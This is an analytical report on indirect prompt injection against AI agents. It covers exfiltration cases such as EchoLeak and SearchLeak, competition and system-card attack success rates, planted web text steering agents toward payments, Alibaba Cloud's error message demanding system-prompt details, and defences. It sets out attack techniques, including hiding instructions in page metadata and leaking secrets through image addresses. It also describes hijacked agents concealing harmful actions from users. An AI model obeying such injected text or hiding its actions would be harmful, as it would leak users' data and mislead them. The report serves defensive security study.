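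The record lists no exploitation, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. EchoLeak therefore shows that a widely used product was vulnerable, but it is not a case of theft. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data exfiltration in a production system. That claim is too strong, because researchers had been demonstrating leaks from ChatGPT and other products since 2023. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or could leak only tightly limited data.

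Willison notes that companies usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, which leaves the other two capabilities in place. A year after EchoLeak, *SearchLeak* (2026), from the security company Varonis, described another route out of Copilot. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot treated the search text in that link as a prompt. It searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's title, which might contain a login code, in the address of an image. The request for that image again reached the attacker through an approved Microsoft service, this time the search engine Bing. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has patched it.

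### When link previews bring the attack in

Attackers can also inject instructions through link previews. Some assistants automatically fetch any web address that appears in a conversation and add the page's title, description and text to the context window. The description often comes from metadata, which the page provides for other software and does not display, so an attacker can put an instruction there that the user is unlikely to see.

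In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) use the term "implicit prompt injection" for a form of indirect prompt injection in which software loads the attacker's text as a routine side effect, without a request from the user. They built a test agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and placed made-up secrets, such as an access key, in its context window. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a page, the software loaded the page's contents, and a planted instruction directed the agent to send the secret to the attacker's server.

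The researchers planted the instruction in the page's title, metadata, body or link text. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it was to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times and measured success by the requests that arrived at the attacker's server, regardless of what the agent told the user.

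The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%), including 238 of the 240 runs with a single request and 185 of the 240 in which it had to split the secret. It never contacted the server in 120 runs with harmless pages, so the planted instructions caused the requests. In 95.0% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless and the secret left only through the network, so a safety check that examined only the answer would have missed those leaks.

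The figures for split secrets are less dependable. Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26.3% of these runs, but in the first three requests in only 15.8%. By their definition, a leak in the first request also counts as a leak in the first three, so the second figure cannot be lower than the first. They also do not report how often all four pieces arrived, so the count of 185 measures how often the agent contacted the server, not how often an attacker could have rebuilt the secret.

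Lan and colleagues describe their set-up as favourable to the attacker. The model could read the secret directly, the system prompt contained little besides instructions for using tools, and the software did not clean the web text. They still call the success rates a lower bound, because they used simple attack text and a more skilled attacker might do better. That reasoning holds for this test agent, but a commercial product with better-trained models and more safeguards could have a much lower rate. Lan and colleagues also suggest that more capable models might be easier to exploit because such models follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but they tested only one model.

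The experiment also did not test the most worrying version of the attack. Lan and colleagues warn that an agent may preview a link that someone merely mentions. In their tests, the user always asked for a summary of the malicious page, so an agent without automatic previews would probably have fetched it too. The finding about output checks does not depend on how the attacker's text arrived, because the agent sent the secret out in a tool call.

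## How often do attacks on tool-using agents succeed in tests?

Published success rates for indirect prompt injection range from well under 1% to more than 90%, and the same model can have rates at both extremes. The rate depends on how skilled the attackers are, how many attempts they get, what they know about the target and what the testers count as a success. It also depends on whether the testers report the share of attempts that worked or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

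### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize pool to see how often people could hijack leading models. It designed the test scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

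Each of the 41 scenarios placed an agent partway through an ordinary job. In 18, the agent used tools for work such as online shopping, finance or healthcare; in 15, it worked on code; and in 8, it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Participants wrote the text for one marked spot in something the agent was about to read, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. The text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action related to its job. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the attacker's marketing email has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

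In most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply, which is often all a user reads. Gray Swan used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, then a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment. The reply had to score above 7 on each. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, two used only the language model, and seven used only the program, so attacks in those seven could succeed without passing the concealment test.

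Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 of the scenarios that count towards these rates, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. (Gray Swan left out four scenarios from a preliminary round.)

These rates understate how often agents took the harmful action, because an attack usually counted as a failure if the agent took the action and then revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second judge in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5's reply passed in 23.7% of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its reported attack success rate. Concealment makes an attack worse, but a harmful action such as paying a fraudster still does damage when the agent reveals it.

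Counting every attempt also lowers the published rates. Participants could see the reply to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and the rates divide successes by all attempts, submitted or not. Of the 67,634 submitted attacks, 12.8% succeeded.

The competition's results don't support Lan and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models might be easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's hijacking rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to be harder to hijack, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and, with so few models, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Within the Claude family, the most capable model was the hardest to hijack, with rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar science scores,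 but their hijacking rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every rerun attack had already worked on at least one model.

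Attacks transferred well from strong models to weak ones and poorly in the other direction. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that beat Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a weakness most models share. If so, an attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would do best to develop the attack against the most resistant one. But 44 attacks are a small sample, and a few skilled participants produced a large share of the competition's successes.

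One template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation, accounted for 63 nearly identical attacks. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers identified 27 attack strategies, and imitating the model's own reasoning had the highest average success rate, at 4.3% of attempts. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that style can outweigh role labels. However, most models in the competition ran with their reasoning turned off, so the strategy may work differently on models that reason before they act.

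Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. A model's output varies from run to run, and the competition tested each attack only once per model, so a single success does not mean that an attack is reliable.

### What the participants knew

Participants in the competition saw the whole conversation up to the attack, the exact action they had to cause and the tools the agent had already used. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. Gray Swan also asked vendors to turn off any filters they ran around their models. But participants had only one turn, so unlike a real attacker, they could not plant a message, see how the agent responded and build on that response in the same conversation.

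Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so effort was uneven, though most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. Gray Swan reduced one source of bias by giving the models random names, different for each participant. This matters because Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable given how much the attackers knew, but not given their skill. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked, and nothing in the design rules out that a much better attacker could succeed more often.

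### Figures from system cards

Developers publish more recent figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between models. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen. Among models from other developers, Muse Spark had the lowest attack success rate within fifteen attempts, at 16.5%.

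In September, Anthropic reported results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a larger version of the benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate was 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for fifteen. Opus 5's rates were 0.4% and 4.8%, higher than in July. The September test also included a fallback that users encounter, in which a classifier passes requests about sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity to an older model, often Claude Opus 4.8. The new attacks are more likely than the fallback to have caused Opus 5's increase, because fallbacks made little difference to Fable 5.1 on this benchmark and did not raise the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.

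OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within fifteen attempts on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This version of Astra is no longer OpenAI's latest model, as the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November.

The last column below shows what the fifteen-attempt rate would be if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success.

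| Model | Attacks in the benchmark | One attempt | Within fifteen attempts | Fifteen independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,804 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,804 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | – | 27.0% | – |
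| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | – | 8.5% | – |

### What repeated attempts add up to

If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For Opus 5 on the July benchmark, 15 independent attempts with a 0.2% success rate would give a 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%, chance of at least one success. Anthropic reports 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the gap, because a rate that rounds to 0.2% must be at least 0.15%, which would still give 2.2%. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is also far too large to be explained by rounding, but rounding alone could explain the gap for Fable 5.1.

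The likely reason is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. For example, if 29 of 30 scenarios resist every attack and attacks on the other succeed 6% of the time, the average success rate for one attempt is 0.2%. With fifteen attempts, there is a 60% chance that at least one succeeds in the weak scenario, which averages to 2.0% across all thirty. These invented numbers reproduce Anthropic's two figures, but a company whose agent resembles the weak scenario would face a 60% risk over fifteen attempts.

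Another test in the Opus 5 card shows this kind of clustering. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the agent operated a computer screen. With the model's reasoning on, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, about 15 in total, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one successful attack.

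Which figure matters depends on the attacker's plan. An attacker targeting one company can keep trying, but succeeds only if that company's agent has a weak point. For an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand strangers, the average success rate matters. If that rate is 0.1% per attempt and the recipients' agents are as vulnerable as those in the test, the expected number of hijacked agents is one, whether or not the attempts are independent.

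*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes a 0.1% success rate from zero, because a thousand attempts on an agent is not an unrealistic number. If attempts were independent, a thousand at 0.1% each would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure for a single target could be far lower or higher, depending on whether that target is one of the weak ones. Anthropic also notes that a real attacker who keeps trying is more likely to be caught.

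### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Gray Swan's benchmark replays attacks that people have already found. A fixed list is easy to run and lets testers compare models on the same attacks, but it tends to make a model look safer than it is. A real attacker can drop attacks that fail and refine those that almost work, while the benchmark keeps every attack unchanged and counts the failures in its average. Fixed lists also become less informative over time. Gray Swan shares attack data with developers to help them make their models more robust, and a model may learn to resist familiar attacks without resisting new ones. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models were at or near the maximum score.

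An adaptive attack changes in response to the model or defence it faces. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, adapts by learning from its results, and Anthropic uses it to test coding agents. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. In the September results, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, it succeeded against Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in every scenario.

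The attacker behind the 90.93% rate had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, which Anthropic describes as a highly permissive threat model, so the figure does not predict what would happen to a company using Opus 5. Probes that check tool results for injected instructions, which Anthropic runs in many of its products, cut the rate to 18.21%. The result still shows how much a low rate depends on the attacker. Even the stronger version was not fully adaptive, because Gray Swan had trained the coding attacker against older models and did not revise it for the new ones.

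Against Fable 5.1, the stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without probes and 12.80% with them. All of its successes came from requests that the classifier had passed to an older model, and none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The LessWrong commentary treats this as good news, under the heading "Prompt Injection Is Approaching Solved", and argues that users should be able to choose to have a request fail rather than fall back to a weaker model.

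The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The classifier determined which requests reached Fable 5.1, so the 2,826 were not a random sample, and it may have diverted the attacks most likely to work. Users also get the whole system, including its fallbacks, so the relevant result for them is that this attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios even with the probes on.

### Coding, browsing and screen control

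In the 2026 competition results, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that used tools, 3.13% on agents that controlled a screen and 2.51% on coding agents. Part of this difference may come from how Gray Swan built the scenarios. It based the coding scenarios on records of real coding sessions, and Dziemian and colleagues think these may resemble the material developers use in safety training. In some of the tool scenarios, a language model made up the tool results.

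The ranking of settings by attack success also varies by model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded much more often when it controlled a screen (16.2%) than when it used tools (8.9%), and Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern at far lower rates. On the September benchmark, attackers beat Fable 5.1 within fifteen attempts in 4.1% of cases when it controlled a screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. Only one attack strategy ranked in the top three for more than one setting. A developer who tests an agent on text alone therefore learns little about how it will behave when it uses a mouse and a web browser.

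Anthropic tests browsing separately, using attacks by professional testers that appear in screenshots or page text. In July it ran 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without product safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts, and at least once in 11 scenarios. None succeeded with auto mode on, which combines its classifier for tool calls with the probes. Claude Cowork, the application in the test, always runs the probes, so the version without safeguards does not exist as a product.

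Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but some risk could remain. If 2.3% of all comparable scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. The September test, with 110 scenarios, produced one success with auto mode on, against Fable 5 after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had generated the attacks in that test against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them. The low rates with auto mode therefore come largely from a fixed list of attacks, and an attacker who could practise against auto mode might do better.

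The models also rank differently in the browsing results than on Gray Swan's benchmark. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 was the most robust in the July browsing results, with 0.93% of attempts succeeding, compared with 3.70% for Opus 5. On Gray Swan's benchmark that month, the attack success rate within fifteen attempts was 5.9% for Sonnet 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

### Comparing one developer with another

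OpenAI reports that 0.21% of indirect attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in its internal tests. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.2% for Opus 5 in July, because the two tests used different attackers and scenarios. OpenAI's attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models, and a model may resist an attacker it has trained against better than an unfamiliar one. On the later Gray Swan benchmarks, which are nearly identical, the success rate within fifteen attempts was 4.8% against Opus 5 and 8.5% against Astra.

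Different tests can rank one developer's models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, which makes Luna the most robust of the three. Luna was the least robust on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to results Anthropic reported in July. Attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts in 43.9% of cases against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol.

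A shared benchmark removes only some of these problems. Anthropic's September results are for Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection but with the classifiers that trigger fallbacks. OpenAI's result is for a version of Astra with safeguards on. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not include extra safeguards. Models that were targets in the competition that supplied the attacks also usually do worse, because participants tailored some of those attacks to them. For this reason, Anthropic warned in July that the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were not directly comparable, and in September it left out models that had been competition targets.

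Settings that seem minor can change a result as much as a new model does. Gray Swan found that some of its tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had left reasoning on because a default had changed. In the July results for the screen-control test without reasoning, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.39% of attempts, compared with 3.57% in September, with the setting corrected and fallbacks included.

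## What harm has been recorded outside tests?

There are four kinds of public evidence about attacks on agents outside tests, and reports often fail to distinguish them. Researchers may demonstrate a flaw in a product, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak, even if nobody exploits it. Someone may plant hostile text where agents might read it, which proves only an attempt. An agent in ordinary use may obey such text. A victim may lose money, data or control of a system. Evidence of one kind does not establish the next, since a planted instruction may never reach an agent, and an agent may obey one that does no damage.

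### Hostile text on the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google first used software to find familiar attack phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage seemed out of place on its page, and had people review the results. Most of the early matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

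Much of the genuine injected text was not malicious. Some website owners played pranks on AI assistants, gave them guidance on summarising a page, or asked them to promote a business. Others wanted to keep agents away, and one site included text meant to lure them to a page that never finishes loading, which could waste their computing resources. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several commands to delete the user's files. It identified no victims, considered the deletion commands unlikely to work, and found little sign that attackers had adopted the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

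Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not give the number of pages, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The figure covers all attempts, whether or not any agent followed the instructions.

The search method probably made attackers look less skilled than they are, because a search for familiar phrases finds crude attacks most easily. It would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which Aim's researchers worded as a note to a human reader. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and no public archive includes the private emails and documents that workplace assistants read.

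### Sites that steer agents towards payments

The attacker behind the fake software documentation that Zscaler described in July 2026, with its $3 licence fee, had ten repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that linked to similar websites. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

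A second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It used hidden text to instruct AI systems to treat the fake site as official and rank it first in searches. Zscaler tested 26 models, and none accepted the fake site when they could also see the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided. An assistant that makes this mistake could send its user to a fraudulent site, even if the assistant makes no payment itself.

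Zscaler identified no victim of either campaign, but *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses". The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone who counts incidents from the monitor would therefore include losses that Zscaler did not find.

In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. This is evidence of preparation, but it does not by itself identify a victim.

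### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

Hostile text can also come from a company the user has good reason to trust. Around 1 December 2026, a developer was using an AI agent to check his resources at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider. The agent used the provider's official command-line tool, a program that takes typed commands. After about an hour of normal use, some requests began to return a long error message addressed to the agent.

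According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the message asked for the user's login name and email address, the computer's public internet address and the location of the project's code. It also asked for the agent's model, task, instructions and list of tools. Cornelißen's *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that this second set of details amounts in practice to the system prompt. The message threatened to reject the agent's requests if the agent did not comply, and suggested that compliance would unlock further access.

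On 2 December Alibaba Cloud said the message was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered it. The company said it would use the information only for security. It also said that in future it would take countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and would no longer send them as prompts.

This explanation is incomplete, because the developer found that a single request could produce the message if it carried the official tool's exact identifying string. Cornelißen adds that it worked even without an access key. These checks come from one person's machine, though, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, had published nearly identical text about 40 minutes before the developer's trouble began. His AI testing tool had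 received the text from a website whose owner had invited researchers to look for flaws. Nobody has confirmed a connection between the two cases.

The developer supplied none of the information. The Hacker News found no evidence that any other agent had supplied any, and Alibaba has not said whether it received any. The case therefore shows that a major provider sent such text to an agent, but not that anyone lost data.

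It also shows why a genuine tool result can be unsafe to obey. The developer checked the server's certificate, the digital proof of its identity, and confirmed that the message came from Alibaba's domain. But a certificate only identifies the sender. Alibaba was authorized to answer questions about its cloud service, but the developer had never given it permission to read files on his computer. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, because an agent that obeyed would have used the developer's access for Alibaba's purposes.

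Restricting the agent to approved websites would not have helped, because the message directed the information to an address on the domain the agent already had to use. Formatting such a request as an error message may also make it more persuasive, because an agent is expected to fix errors that block its task. The fake licence fee in Zscaler's first campaign exploited the same expectation.

Labelling tool results as untrusted does not always stop a model from following commands injected into them. Cornelißen describes a case in ARTEX, a framework for testing computer systems by attacking them. ARTEX marked tool output as untrusted, but the model still executed an injected command. He reports no resulting loss.

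### Confirmed losses

The clearest public case of financial loss is the May 2026 transfer from the wallet assigned to Grok. If the attacker returned about 80% of the tokens, as reported, the remaining loss was about $31,000 to $40,000.

The compromise of Cline's coding tool in February put unrequested software on developers' machines. That harm is confirmed, but the role of prompt injection is less certain because the evidence for it comes from outside the company.

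There is less public evidence of prompt attacks running up someone's computing bill. Unbounded Consumption, the entry that covers wasted computation, rose from tenth to sixth place in OWASP's 2026 list. Invicti attributes the rise to a new emphasis on the gap between the attacker's tiny cost and the victim's large one. This is a reason to expect losses, but it is not a recorded case of one.

Fraudulent use of computing resources does not always involve a prompt attack. OWASP lists both stolen credentials and crafted prompts as ways to trigger expensive computation, and someone with a stolen access key can run a model at the key owner's expense. An agent can also waste money by accident, so it is impossible to tell from the bill alone whether there was an attacker. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told the security company ReversingLabs that an attack and an agent stuck in a loop can have the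 same effects, including an exhausted budget and slower service for everyone else.

### The dispute over OWASP's incident count

OWASP checked its practitioners' vote against incident data for the first time in the 2026 edition of its top ten. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, told ReversingLabs that the project had collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for classifiers to sort them by type of risk. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone.

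OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". In a passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes, it says teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Invicti takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working. Alternatively, few attackers may be trying because the attacks are still difficult or unprofitable.

The number of incidents doesn't show which explanation is right, because strong defences and a lack of attackers would both produce few successful attacks. Telling them apart requires the number of failed attempts. OpenAI's report that most known attempts on ChatGPT fail gives some support to OWASP's explanation, as do the low success rates of attacks on recent models in tests. Wilson also said that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, safeguards outside the model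 must be the main reason the count is low.

Strong defences also cannot explain why so few people with weak defences have been victims. OWASP's argument concerns mature security teams, and many agents have no such team. OpenClaw had tens of thousands of active instances, and even Cline, a software company, left its agent open to strangers. If skilled criminals were attacking agents on a large scale, losses should be appearing in places like these. The small number of public cases fits better with the view that attacks were still rare, at least against targets with something to steal.

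Google says attackers weigh costs against benefits. It says prompt attacks used to be difficult, and hijacked systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably. It expects both to change as AI systems become more capable and attackers use agents to automate their work.

This kind of attack can earn very little. Suppose 1,000 agents visit the fake documentation site, 5% of them can spend money without approval, and 15% of those pay the $3 fee. The attacker would receive seven or eight payments, worth less than $25. The 15% matches the share of models that paid in Zscaler's test, but the other figures are invented. If half the agents could spend without approval, the attacker would earn ten times as much, even if the models were no easier to fool. Attacks could therefore become profitable just because users let more agents spend without approval.

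Under-reporting is also a plausible partial explanation for prompt injection's low rank, but only if it affects prompt injection more than other risks. It may well do so, because a hijacked agent can hide what it has done, whereas a user can often see a false answer. Misinformation ranked near the top of OWASP's incident data, although practitioners had voted it near the bottom.

How OWASP sorted its records may also lower the count. Several entries on the list describe the results of an attack, so EchoLeak could fit under Sensitive Information Disclosure or Improper Output Handling as well as Prompt Injection. If a short public record describes a leak but not its cause, a classifier would have no reason to choose Prompt Injection.

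Vulnerability databases also list flaws, such as EchoLeak, that nobody is known to have exploited, so the total of 7,714 does not represent that many cases of harm. Advait Patel, a security engineer, was only partly right when he told ReversingLabs that the incident data shows what has caused harm in the real world.

Confirmed losses from prompt attacks were still rare in public records up to early December 2026, probably partly because there were few profitable targets. OWASP is right that the count is a poor measure of risk, but the effect it attributes to defences remains a hypothesis. The low count offers little reassurance to an operator whose agent can spend money or run commands without approval, since most of the agents it reflects may have given attackers much less to steal.

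## Which defences limit the harm a hijacked agent can do?

Training and filters reduce the share of attacks on an agent that succeed, while restrictions on tools, data and network access limit the damage from those that do. A trained model's measured failure rate may not hold for attacks unlike those in the test, but a payment limit in the surrounding software holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the software enforces it correctly.

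Researchers often test both kinds on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark introduced with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, set in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. Later versions have more than 900 cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), each case pairs an ordinary task with one planted by an attacker, and a program checks the accounts to see, for example, whether money has moved.

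AgentDojo's attacks come from a fixed list and are fairly simple. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark for teams of agents, and GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 cases without any added defence. Low attack success rates on AgentDojo are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest models would fare against skilled attackers. The benchmark is more useful for measuring how much ordinary work a defence prevents.

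### Training the model and filtering its input

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which proposes this training, compares an ordinary language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The original method used artificial conflicts between three levels of authority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and accounts for how serious each violation is.

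A hierarchy of this kind does not make a model safe on its own. OpenAI trained one into its open model gpt-oss-20b. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacked that model on 40 AgentDojo tasks with a program that revised its attack text after each failure. The program succeeded at least once on 92.5% of the tasks, with up to 248 attempts at each. The group had no version of the model without the hierarchy to compare, so the result does not show how much the training helped.

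Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks and rewards it for resisting them. Anthropic does this by placing injected instructions in simulated web pages and rewarding Claude for identifying and refusing them. It also uses input classifiers, separate models that scan outside content for signs of an attack. In a test of its browser assistant against an adaptive attacker, 8.0% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improved safeguards reduced the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%, so they made more difference than the choice between the two models.

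Classifiers can also stop legitimate work. He et al. tested two of them, PromptGuard and PIGuard, on the small open model Qwen3-4B with five fixed AgentDojo attacks. PromptGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 10.3%, and PIGuard reduced it to 3.3%. But under attack, the agent completed only 25.5% of its users' tasks with PromptGuard and 33.8% with PIGuard, compared with 44.5% without a defence. This is probably because the classifiers discard the whole tool result, including the information the task needs. An attacker who only wants to stop a firm from processing its invoices could therefore benefit from the classifier.

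Adaptive testing has defeated many published defences, including the 12 that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

### When more training attacks do not help

Developers often use automated attackers to collect successful attacks, then train the model on them. An attacker with more successes would seem likely to supply better training material. A study by He and colleagues tested this by running two published programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

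The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on the 40 AgentDojo tasks. The best attack against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection hijacked it on 19 tasks (47.5%), and the best attack against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's hijacked it on 11 (27.5%).

He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. An attack program that finds a working technique can keep earning rewards by rewording it. Both programs include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, not technique. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests that when a vendor cites thousands of successful test attacks, buyers can fairly ask how many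 were really the same attack.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates do not describe agents in general. They also compared the two collections using another model and another training method. PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but apart from the 19 against 11, the results differed by only one or two tasks. He and colleagues do not claim that repetition is the only cause.

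The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards its attack program for finding techniques it has not used before. It collected 8,299 attacks, more than either rival. After the same reinforcement learning, the worst-case attack success rate was 20.0%, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. PIPETTE's full training method also teaches the model to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. The full method cut the adaptive attack's success rate against gpt-oss-20b from 92.5% to 10.0%. The attacker still succeeded on four of the 40 tasks while using a small model to write its attacks.

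### Taking away powers

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its job requires, which for the invoice assistant rules out a tool for changing bank details. A developer can apply the same principle to each task. In a defence called Tool Filter, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, and the software withdraws the rest. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) found that this reduced successful AgentDojo injections against GPT-4o from 152 to 20. Tool Filter cannot help when the attacker's goal requires the same tool as the user's task.

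To prevent data theft, a developer can remove any one part of the lethal trifecta, but which part an agent can do without depends on its job. A research agent can often work without private data, but an email assistant needs both private data and strangers' messages, so the developer has to restrict what it sends.

Sandboxes and network restrictions limit what an agent can reach, but they cannot check whether a permitted action serves the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows outgoing email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

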